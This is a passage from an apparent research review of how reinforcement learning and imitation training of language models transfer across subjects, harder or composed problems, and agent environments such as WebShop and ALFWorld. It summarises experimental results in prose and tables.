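Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two methods on much smaller changes of task, using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. It trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then was tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trained with compass directions such as "north", then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the new rule each time. One further test changed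 the colour of the cards, and another changed the city. All scores in the table come from the changed version of the task, and both methods started from the same model, which had already received some training by imitation.

| What changed | Start | After reinforcement learning | After more imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values (images) | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
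| Direction words (text) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words (images) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while further imitation training lowered them all. With imitation, the score on direction words collapsed almost completely, probably because the model kept answering with compass points, which the changed task does not accept. Gains from reinforcement learning on the text version of the card game also grew with the number of chances the model had to check and revise its answer during training, from 0.5 points with one check to 6.0 with ten.

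All of these changes are much smaller than a move from mathematics to law. A new rule for the same card game is at most a new environment of a familiar kind, so the results do not contradict the losses that Hu and colleagues found in other subjects. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed a first stage of imitation. Without it, every run on the card game failed because the base model's responses were too rambling for the grader to extract an answer.

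### Subjects that help each other

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested a wider range of subjects. Their dataset, GURU, contains 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, the model must work out a short program's output or input without running it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B-Base on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them on all six. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but improved substantially at logic, simulation or tables only after training on that same domain. The pattern was much the same for both model sizes.

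Cheng, Hao and colleagues propose that this happens because pretraining covers mathematics, code and science heavily, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out ability that is already there. They cite findings that even random rewards can improve a Qwen model's mathematics, though they do much less for other model families. But they did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained, and the difficulty of the tests could explain some of the pattern. Training in other domains raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests, but raised them much less on the harder AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. It raised scores almost not at all on the tests with the lowest starting scores, which were in logic and simulation.

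Even within a domain, training seems to have helped mainly on the datasets that the training problems came from. The team trained a 7-billion-weight model on all of GURU, whose table questions come from two datasets, HiTab and MultiHiertt. This model scored 74% on HiTab, while three public models of the same size, trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored between 50% and 54%. On FinQA, a set of table questions not included in GURU, it scored 34.7% and the others scored between 34.3% and 37.6%. The pattern was the same for the 32-billion-weight models. The comparison is loose because the models had different training recipes. If it holds, a developer may need several datasets for each subject as well as a range of subjects.

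Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, concluded that mathematics training helps with puzzles and harms programming. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on several datasets. After 10,000 mathematics problems, the base model's average on two puzzle tests rose from 9% to 24%, and its average on two programming tests fell from 67% to 61%. Training on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, lowered the programming average to 30%. Transfer from puzzles to mathematics looked better, with the base model's score on MATH500 rising from 56% to 68% after training on Knights and Knaves, in which a solver works out who is lying.

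In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues took two Qwen3 models that could already follow instructions, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and trained separate copies on mathematics, science, code, instruction following and the use of software tools. Training on mathematics, science or code mostly raised scores in the other two. Mathematics training raised the science score by about 5 points, nearly as much as training on science itself. Training on instruction following or tool use changed scores in mathematics, science and code by at most 2 points. Training on instruction following also lowered the smaller model's tool-use score by 9.8 points.

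*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports the same mutual gains among mathematics, science and code, although in its experiments instruction training also improved reasoning. Performance on agent tasks, in which a model acts through tools, did not improve when the model was trained on any other single subject.

Wu and colleagues also compared how each kind of training changed a model's weights, using a measure that equals 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In a middle layer of the larger model, mathematics and science scored 0.051, while every pair involving instruction following or tool use scored within about 0.002 of zero. Training on even related subjects therefore changed the weights in almost unrelated directions, but the pairs with the highest similarity also tended to improve each other's test results the most. This offers some evidence for the idea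 behind the strategy theory, although that theory concerns overlap in how a model represents prompts, not in how its weights change.

When trained on all five subjects together, the larger model beat the mathematics specialist by about 7 points on each of two AIME exams, despite seeing fewer mathematics prompts (25,800 versus 38,400). The mixed run was longer overall, but the extra training was in other subjects, so some of the gain probably came from them. Instruction following showed no such benefit, and the mixed model scored 5 points below the specialist on the harder of two instruction tests.

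### Answer formats and starting scores

Much of the apparent conflict over puzzles and programming comes from prompt templates, the fixed wording placed around a question to specify how a model should lay out its reasoning and answer. Li and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on Knights and Knaves with one template, then tested the trained model with three templates. In the table, MBPP is a set of short programming exercises and Zebra is a set of logic-grid puzzles.

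| Template at test | Countdown | MBPP | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 19.4% | 51.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen's usual template | 20.8% | 64.4% | 0.6% |
| Base template | 0.0% | 3.0% | 16.2% |

The template alone changed the MBPP score by 61 points and the Zebra score by 30. Shifts that large can easily be mistaken for transfer or forgetting. Mathematics training lowered the base model's score on MBPP from 64.8% to 39.2% but raised its score on HumanEval, another set of programming exercises, from 70.1% to 82.0%. A general loss of programming ability is unlikely to explain both changes. Countdown training lowered both scores sharply. In the instruction-tuned model, however, none of the mathematics data lowered the average programming score by more than about 7 points, so much of the base model's decline probably came from changes in the form of its answers. A smaller loss remains,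 and it conflicts with the gains other teams found.

The base model's low starting score explains most of the gain on Zebra. It scored 0.3%, and training on mathematics or code raised that to 21% or 31%, but the instruction-tuned version scored 31.5% without any reinforcement learning. The starting score on Knights and Knaves was more meaningful. Training on mathematics raised the base model from 18% to 27% there, a gain of 9 points, while training on the puzzles themselves raised it to 94%, a gain of 76 points. This agrees with GURU's finding that logic needs its own data.

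Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, give a reason to doubt that gains in programming after mathematics training come from mathematics in particular. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, either mathematics problems with checkable answers or requests from open-ended conversation. A second model, trained on human preferences, scored the conversational replies without using a reference answer.

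| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Conversation training improved mathematics and programming as much as mathematics training did, and a thousand conversational prompts were enough for most of that gain. Yin and colleagues found that only 1.8% of the base model's answers on MATH500 had failed because of their format, so its reasoning had become more reliable. They did not check this for programming, where the starting scores look odd. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9% on HumanEval, far below the smaller model's 58.5%, and reached 87.2% after mathematics training, which taken literally is a transfer ratio of almost 4.

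These results suggest that early reinforcement learning on a base model brings a general improvement that depends little on the subject. They also offer another explanation for the asymmetry that Hu and colleagues proposed. Unstructured training may improve mathematics because almost any training does, while good conversation depends on qualities that checking the final answer never rewards.

### Differences between models that survive matched comparison

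Some results still conflict when researchers hold the data and method fixed. Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 in other subjects. The small DeepSeek model had gained 3.13 points in mathematics but lost 1.81 in other subjects. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the two changes was about 5 points for each model, and conclude that both generalised poorly. For a developer deciding what to build, it matters more that one model improved in the untrained subjects and the other got worse.

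The comparison of Qwen and Gemma by Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave a similar result on a larger scale. After the same mathematics training, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen improved on planning and on a test of common sense about time, while Gemma got worse at both. On tool use, as described earlier, Gemma improved and Qwen got worse. Both models got worse on two tests of refusing harmful requests, Qwen by about 8 points and Gemma by between 1 and 2. The model family may not be the cause of these differences. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not. Gemma also gained only 2 points in mathematics, against 12 for Qwen, so there was much less improvement that could transfer.

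The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on either a full range of mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. Training on mostly hard problems led to a higher score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test (21.7% against 15.8%) but a lower one on the HumanEval programming test (73.1% against 82.3%). Studies of mathematics training can therefore find different effects on programming because they used problems of different difficulty.

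Transfer also occurs in models other than Qwen and Llama. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight OLMo model on constraint puzzles alone, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of hard mathematics problems it could solve when allowed repeated attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Reinforcement learning accounted for about 13 of those 20 points. Just over half of those 13 points came from a modified method that kept the model trying out hypotheses and backtracking, which ordinary reinforcement learning had suppressed.

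### From small open models to frontier models

The largest models in these experiments had 32 billion weights, and the 2026 replication of Huan and colleagues' work used models of 12 and 14 billion. Frontier developers train larger models on many subjects at once, starting from models that already produce readable answers. These models mostly can't make the easy gains that a raw base model makes from any reinforcement learning, so experiments on base models probably exaggerate how much training on one more subject would improve results in the others. Because frontier models start with readable answers, they should also rarely collapse because of unreadable ones.

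There is little evidence on how model size affects transfer. The division between domains in GURU looked much the same at 7 and 32 billion weights. Hu and colleagues found that, within families of public models, gains in trained subjects grew faster with size than gains elsewhere. A larger model would then be more capable overall but have a lower transfer ratio. This trend is far from settled, because their sample included the Absolute Zero models, whose results outside programming went from a large loss at 7 billion weights to a large gain at 14 billion.

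Another doubt is that short experiments may overstate the transfer ratio of a long run. In Hu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the gap between trained and untrained subjects widened as training went on, then levelled off after about one pass through the data. Yin and colleagues' runs took about three hours on eight processors, and the single-domain runs on GURU used only 3,000 problems each.

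Training on mathematics, code or science improves performance in the other two more than in other subjects, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to frontier models. It appears in both base and instruction-tuned models and in datasets built by different teams, although nearly all of the evidence comes from Qwen models. A model already trained on mathematics and code would therefore probably learn something from a legal or accounting environment that it would not learn from more mathematics, but these experiments give little indication of how much.

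## Harder, recombined and unfamiliar problems within a trained subject

A developer training a model on mathematics has to choose which problems to use. A modest set is enough if practice on easy problems carries over to hard ones and skills learned separately combine by themselves. Otherwise, the developer needs problems for each level of difficulty, combination of skills and method of solution. Several teams have tested for this transfer using problems generated from templates, so they know exactly how the test problems differ from the training ones.

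### Three tests in mathematics

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. They used these generators to test a model on harder versions of trained problems, problems that combine two trained skills, and problems that need a new approach.

| Test | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
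| Harder | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a dodecagon |
| Recombined | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| New approach | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can make | Count the n-letter words that n−1 copies each of a, b and c can make |

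Working through the cases is a sensible way to solve the training problem about words, but for the test problem it is much quicker to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that use only one letter.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems for each setting. Transfer to harder problems varied greatly by topic. After training on the two lowest levels of logic-grid puzzles, the model gained 61 points on new puzzles at those levels and 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the trained levels and 8 points on harder problems. A developer could therefore leave most of the harder logic puzzles out of training, but not the harder geometry problems. In some topics, training helped little even on the next level up. For greatest common divisors, where difficulty rises with the number of digits in the answer, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level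 3 from 6% to 10%, and training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 unchanged at 3%.

Training raised accuracy much less on recombined problems than on the separate skills. Accuracy on one skill, rotating polygons, rose by nearly 70 points from 13%, but on most combined problems it rose by about 6 points or not at all. It did not rise on problems that asked for the common divisor of two polynomials. Sun, Hu and colleagues had excluded combinations that a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other. In their polynomial example, the two expressions factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. The model had practised finding roots, but no training problem showed that polynomials can have common divisors. Some of these tests therefore require a new idea as well as a combination of old ones.

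Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that need a new approach. Training on matrix rank raised accuracy on ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered it from 70% to 40% on problems that need a new approach. The strategy theory of Cheng, Huang and colleagues predicts this kind of loss when training rewards one method and the test needs another.

"New" here means absent from the training problems, though the approach may have appeared in a model's pretraining data. When Maniparambil and colleagues tested their 7-billion-weight OLMo model on 100 of the new-approach problems, the base model solved 42 within 32 attempts. Of the rest, 34 were not solved by any version of the model, before or after training. That left only about 24 problems on which reinforcement learning could make a difference.

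### Programs the base model never solved

Reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a skill even when the model initially fails every attempt. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with DELTA, their collection of programming problems. Part of DELTA adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team created 14 families of puzzles and invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have read solutions in that language during pretraining.

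In one family, called HAS, the program must accept any tape that contains a given run of colours, such as blue-red-red-red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. One of its failed programs rejected every tape that began with red, although the run could start later. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress, so the team first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. After about 100 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, but that was enough for the team to return to all-or-nothing rewards. The rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%, so stopping at step 500 would have missed the improvement.

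The 742 training puzzles were enough for the model to master HAS, but not every other family prepared it for HAS. The team trained two copies on the same basic puzzles and then gave each a different intermediate family of similar difficulty. One practised matching repeated colour patterns and went on to master HAS. The other practised reading the colours as a binary number and comparing that number with a threshold, and this copy stalled. The number of families a developer needs thus depends on how many distinct methods the subject contains, even within one small programming language. Even with partial credit, the model never wrote a fully correct program for a family that required adding colours to the front of the tape.

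Sun, Cao and colleagues used a different set of problems to test how far a new skill extends. In these problems, the model writes a program to predict where a bouncing object will be at a given time. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-weight model on 1,000 basic scenes from each of six families, including a rotating container, a moving container and gravity. The harder scenes had faster objects, containers with more sides and more complicated motion.

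| Test scenes | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| New scenes at the trained difficulty | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| Perfectly repeating motion | near 0% |

The success on combined scenes contrasts with the results in *OMEGA*. The team attributes this to the fact that a program can join a module for a rotating container to one for gravity, whereas the mathematics problems require a new step of reasoning. Six features make 15 possible pairs, and the model could handle the pairs tested here without training on them. Difficulty was a more serious limit, since the model had almost no skill left on problems three levels harder.

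The result for repeating motion is harder to interpret. Sun, Cao and colleagues treat it as a failure to find a new approach, but an accurate general simulator would handle a repeating path like any other. The programs may instead have been inaccurate. This test also used a different form of prompt.

### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model can learn the general skill of composing functions. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that alter strings of letters, each with a meaningless name such as func_16. One function removes adjacent repeated letters and another appends the string's mirror image, so applying them in turn to "tihess" gives "tihes" and then "tihessehit". The model first learned the functions by imitating correct answers. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with the definitions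 hidden and only the final string graded. The team kept some functions out of this stage for testing.

Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two-function problems and close to zero on longer ones. Training on two-function problems raised accuracy to 64% on new pairs. It also raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the model had never trained on either length. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the same two-function problems reached only 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on three-function problems.

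The types of error also changed. Before the two-function training, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the composition altogether. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

The skill also carried over to the number game Countdown. A model that had learned basic Countdown by imitation solved 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including two-function problems raised it to 35%. Neither run included reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had learned to compose string functions but had no basic training in Countdown failed completely. Some of the roughly 15-point gain from composition training may reflect more persistent reasoning, since Countdown requires a search for the right operations, while the string problems state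 which functions to apply.

If composition is a general skill, a subject needs far fewer training tasks. Twenty-five functions make 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 ordered triples, so writing tasks for every combination would be impractical. The experiment suggests that a developer could teach each function once, train on a sample of pairs and get some success on the rest. But the 15% success rate on four-function problems is too low for practical use, so longer combinations would still need their own training.

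### Why practice on the parts is not enough

Yuan and colleagues suggest that *OMEGA* found little transfer to combined problems because its training included no combinations. A follow-up, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), supports this explanation. He, Li and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion weights to edit data structures such as lists and search trees. One copy practised single operations and another practised sequences of them, for the same number of training steps. Practising single operations barely improved performance on sequences, while practising sequences improved performance on both. The same pattern appeared in a small test of software tool use, where one copy practised requests that needed a single call and the other practised requests that needed several.

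Their mathematical account explains why a low error rate on the parts guarantees so little. If ε is the error rate on single steps, then

probability of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

Each situation the model can face has a ratio, which is the average number of times it arises in a correct run through the whole task divided by its share of the single-step training. C is the largest of these ratios. For a task of 30 steps whose situations match the training, C is 30, so a model with a 1% error rate on single steps could fail up to 30% of whole tasks. If one situation arises once in every whole task but makes up only one in 1,000 training steps, a model that always gets it wrong and makes no other mistakes has a single-step error rate of 0.1% but fails every whole task. Training on whole tasks fixes this, because such situations then arise as often as they do in use.

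Other studies suggest limits to what reinforcement learning can add by itself. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model that already had the separate skills learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if it had first imitated some two-part examples. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on programs that transform coloured grids. Reinforcement learning produced no two-step programs in a model that had seen only one-step examples. Imitating 250 two-step examples raised the share of two-step problems solved within 64 attempts from zero to 33.6%. Adding 500 three-step examples raised success on three-step problems from 1.0% to 10.6%, but on four-step problems only from 1.4% to 2.4%.

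Two differences probably account for much of the conflict. The string model could already solve some composed problems before reinforcement learning began, so training had successes to reinforce, whereas the grid model had none. The string model was also told which functions to apply, while the grid model had to work out the steps from examples of inputs and outputs. Many real tasks also leave the steps unstated, as when a client asks an accountant to reconcile two ledgers and seldom lists the operations needed.

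How well a model combines operations depends on how they are nested as well as how many there are. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and unfamiliar forms of expression. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and they remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

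### Getting more tasks out of existing problems

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a model uses up a fixed set of problems. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on 12,000 mathematics problems. Within 50 steps, it was solving more than half of them on every attempt. That share then settled at about 75%, leaving roughly 3,000 useful problems. They made new problems by feeding the answer to one into another. If the first answer is 7, they call it X, define Y as 6 less than X, and replace the number 1 in the second problem with Y. This turned the 12,000 problems into 199,000. The table gives average scores on four sets of competition mathematics after training.

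| Model size (weights) | 12,000 original problems | 12,000 combined problems | 199,000 combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 18.8% | 20.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 21.6% | 23.9% |
| 14 billion | 25.7% | 30.4% | 31.8% |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | 30.1% | 29.8% |

For every model, at least half of the improvement came from replacing the original problems with the same number of combined ones. The 30-billion-parameter result exaggerates the benefit, because that model scored lower after ordinary training than the 4-billion-parameter one. The other three results suggest that the method keeps working on larger models, and that a developer with a stock of solved problems can postpone buying new ones.

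Combining problems adds little if the result has a shortcut. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as a single half-turn rotation. Ma and Anand's 8-billion-weight model solved 0.6% of two-step problems after training on examples with such shortcuts, compared with 18.3% after training on examples without them. The number of tasks in a training set can therefore greatly overstate how much a model learns from it.

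Recombining problems cannot supply a method that is missing from all of them. A developer needs examples of that method, and it may help to vary the solutions as well as the problems. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared two copies of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model on *OMEGA*. Each copy imitated 50,000 correct solutions before identical reinforcement learning, but one copy's solutions used a wide range of strategies while the other's used similar ones. On unseen problems that combined or transformed the basic skills, the copy trained on varied strategies solved 45.4% within 64 attempts, and the other solved 39.4%.

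## Training an agent in one environment and testing it in others

In most of the experiments described so far, a model gave a single reply. An agent instead takes an action, sees the result and chooses its next action, often dozens of times before a grader scores the outcome. Even when the subject is familiar, a new environment may accept different commands, describe the situation differently or respond differently to mistakes, and any of these differences can keep a skill from carrying over.

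Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, separately in each of five text environments. They then tested every trained model in all five.

| Environment | The agent's job | Main actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a request | search, click | Partial credit |
| SearchQA | Answer questions using a search engine | search, answer | All or nothing |
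| TextCraft | Craft items from the game Minecraft | get, craft, check inventory | All or nothing |
| ALFWorld | Do household chores, such as heating food and putting it away | go to, open, take, heat, clean | All or nothing |
| BabyAI | Find and handle objects in a grid world | turn, move, pick up, toggle | Partial credit |

### Gains inside and outside the trained environment

The next table shows how far training moved the 7-billion-weight model's scores, in points. Gains in the trained environment are in bold.

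| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.13 |
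| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.23 |

Averaging over the five training runs gives

held-in gain = (57.91 + 14.93 + 47.25 + 65.44 + 21.79) / 5 = 41.46

held-out gain = (4.75 + 5.91 + 6.65 + 3.13 − 3.23) / 5 = 3.44

transfer ratio = 3.44 / 41.46 = 0.08

The smaller model gained 50.7 points held-in and 3.3 held-out, a ratio of 0.07.

Even these small held-out gains depend heavily on one test. Fifteen of the 20 changes outside the trained environment are positive, but BabyAI accounts for about three-fifths of the total gain. Without it, the average held-out gain falls to 1.7 points. BabyAI is a forgiving test because it lists the valid actions for the agent at every turn, and the model already scored 67% there. The improvement may resemble the general one that Yin and colleagues saw, which depended little on whether training used mathematics or conversation.

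Training in other environments did not, on average, improve agents' performance on SearchQA or ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues point out that both accept only exactly worded actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens.", so an agent that words a command incorrectly gets no hint about how to correct it.

The largest single transfer was 18.5 points, from SearchQA to WebShop, plausibly because the model learned to search better. Before training, it tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search bar and then lose track among irrelevant products. After practicing with a search engine in SearchQA, it searched for the important details and picked out the right item. Transfer from WebShop to SearchQA was only 2.1 points, so training in two environments that share a skill does not necessarily improve that skill equally.

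### Easy tasks prepare an agent for hard ones

Transfer within an environment was far stronger. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard according to how often the untrained 7-billion-weight model succeeded. They then trained one copy on only the easy tasks and another on only the hard ones. These are the scores on new hard tasks:

| Environment | Before training | After easy tasks | After hard tasks |
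|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4% | 77.5% | 81.4% |
| SearchQA | 10.4% | 21.1% | 27.0% |
| TextCraft | 16.0% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4% | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| BabyAI | 47.9% | 76.1% | 77.9% |

In WebShop, easy training produced a 60.1-point gain, 94% of the gain from hard training. The share was similar in ALFWorld and BabyAI, and lower in TextCraft (76%) and SearchQA (64%). Transfer to harder mathematics problems was much less reliable in experiments by Sun, Hu and colleagues.

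A likely reason is that agents make much of their early progress by learning how their environment works. The untrained model scored only 44% on the easy shopping tasks, so it had plenty to learn about searching the shop and choosing a product. That knowledge helps with every purchase in WebShop but not with heating an apple in ALFWorld. Training could therefore transfer almost fully to harder tasks in the same environment but hardly at all to other environments. If so, a developer can use fewer tasks in each environment but still needs as many environments.

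### The damage from BabyAI

Training in BabyAI cut the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's list of valid actions. An agent that can always choose from a list may stop working out for itself which actions are possible, and then struggle in an environment that doesn't provide one.

Researchers at Stanford tested this explanation with the 3-billion-weight model. They trained one copy in BabyAI with the list of valid actions at every turn and another with only a few fixed examples of how to write a command. When tested with the list, both copies scored about 32%, up from 27.3% before training. Without it, they scored 27.3% and 28.1%, compared with 18.8% for the untrained model, so neither had come to depend on it. In ALFWorld, both copies succeeded 1.3% of the time, the same as the untrained model, and showing them a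 list of valid actions made no difference.

The experiment is good evidence that the agent did not come to depend on the list within BabyAI. It is much weaker evidence about the harm in other environments. A success rate of 1.3% on 80 games is a single win, which leaves almost no room for a decline, and the experiment did not include WebShop, where the large loss had occurred.

The original results for the smaller model give a stronger reason to doubt the explanation. Training in BabyAI, with the same list, raised that model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4% and lowered its ALFWorld score from 13.2% to 4.5%. For the explanation to hold, the list would have to damage different skills in two models from the same family. Xi and colleagues also report only one score for each combination, so chance differences between training runs could be large. In the conference version of the paper, *Does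 Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, they changed their description of transfer to unseen environments from "weaker" to "unstable", which fits these results better.

### Training in a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight model in one environment and then another, trying all 20 ordered pairs. Training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by only 2.0 points on average. The losses were largest for TextCraft, at 4 to 9 points, and close to zero for WebShop and BabyAI. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning does little damage to earlier skills.

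However, the first environment gave the model no lasting advantage in the second. Xi and colleagues conclude that training in sequence matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone, but their final scores show this in only five of the 20 pairs. On average, the model's final score in the second environment was 2.3 points lower than when it trained there alone. The worst case was BabyAI, where the model scored 75.6% after training in ALFWorld first, compared with 88.8% without it.

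Adding a second training environment also did little for the three untrained ones. Their scores averaged 3.8 points above the original model's, compared with 3.4 points for untrained environments after training in one. Two environments are still very few, and experiments with hundreds are a better test of whether training in more of them helps.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the BabyAI score from 67.0% to 49.7%, while the reverse order raised it to 76.3%. Xi and colleagues suggest that it helps to start with an environment that gives generous feedback and then move to a stricter one. They base this on SearchQA and BabyAI, where starting with BabyAI left the model 15.6 points better at TextCraft and 10.0 points better at ALFWorld.

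They also trained the model in all five environments, both in sequence and with the tasks mixed together. The two methods performed about equally well, although long sequences caused some forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. A developer can therefore train one model in several environments without much interference, but on this evidence they still have to build each environment.

### Which environments do less damage elsewhere

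Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked which kind of environment developers should train an agent in if they don't know where it will be used. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first had it imitate example episodes from every environment except Sokoban. They ran each experiment three times.

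Every score outside the trained environment then fell. The table shows the average change across the other three environments, along with two properties that Liu and colleagues thought might explain the differences.

| Trained in | Held-in gain | Average change elsewhere | Characters in each state description | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
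| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The number of characters measures how much information the agent must read before each action. The number of steps is a proxy for planning difficulty, and every failed episode counts as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both measures, while WebShop requires less planning and ALFWorld gives the agent less to read.

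The realism of the training environment did not predict how well the model did in other environments. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet the model scored 13.0% in SciWorld after training on Sokoban and 10.0% after training in ALFWorld. Both kinds of training lowered its score, which was 18.0% beforehand.

The amount of learning could also explain the difference, since the model improved most when trained on ALFWorld and also lost most in the other environments. To check this, Liu and colleagues doubled the length of the Sokoban run. The gain on Sokoban itself rose to 68.4 points, more than the gain on ALFWorld. The average loss in the other environments rose to 4.7 points, still about 2 points less than the 6.7 lost after training on ALFWorld. Four environments are too few to establish which of their many differences matters, and Liu and colleagues call the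 evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

*State2State* (2026) also reports that training does not always transfer between similar settings. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks in the science laboratory did little to improve the agent's performance in the household. Training the agent to reach situations recorded during earlier exploration of the laboratory transferred better. The goals an agent practises may therefore matter as much as the setting.

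### Irrelevant details, reasoning and earlier training

Liu and colleagues next changed the amount of information directly by adding details unrelated to the goal, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the training episodes. Researchers had long used similar randomisation in games and robotics. Of 15 scores outside the trained environments, 11 rose, three fell and one stayed the same, with an average improvement of 2.8 points. Gains in the trained environments hardly changed. In one of the largest improvements, the added details raised the ALFWorld score after WebShop training from 17.0% to 25.8%.

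This is a useful result for a change that takes almost no effort. The change reduced the damage from training but seldom produced positive transfer, since 14 of the 15 scores remained below the starting model's. The experiment also doesn't show that richer environments are better in general. The improvement could come from practice at ignoring clutter, which a world with more relevant information would not necessarily provide.

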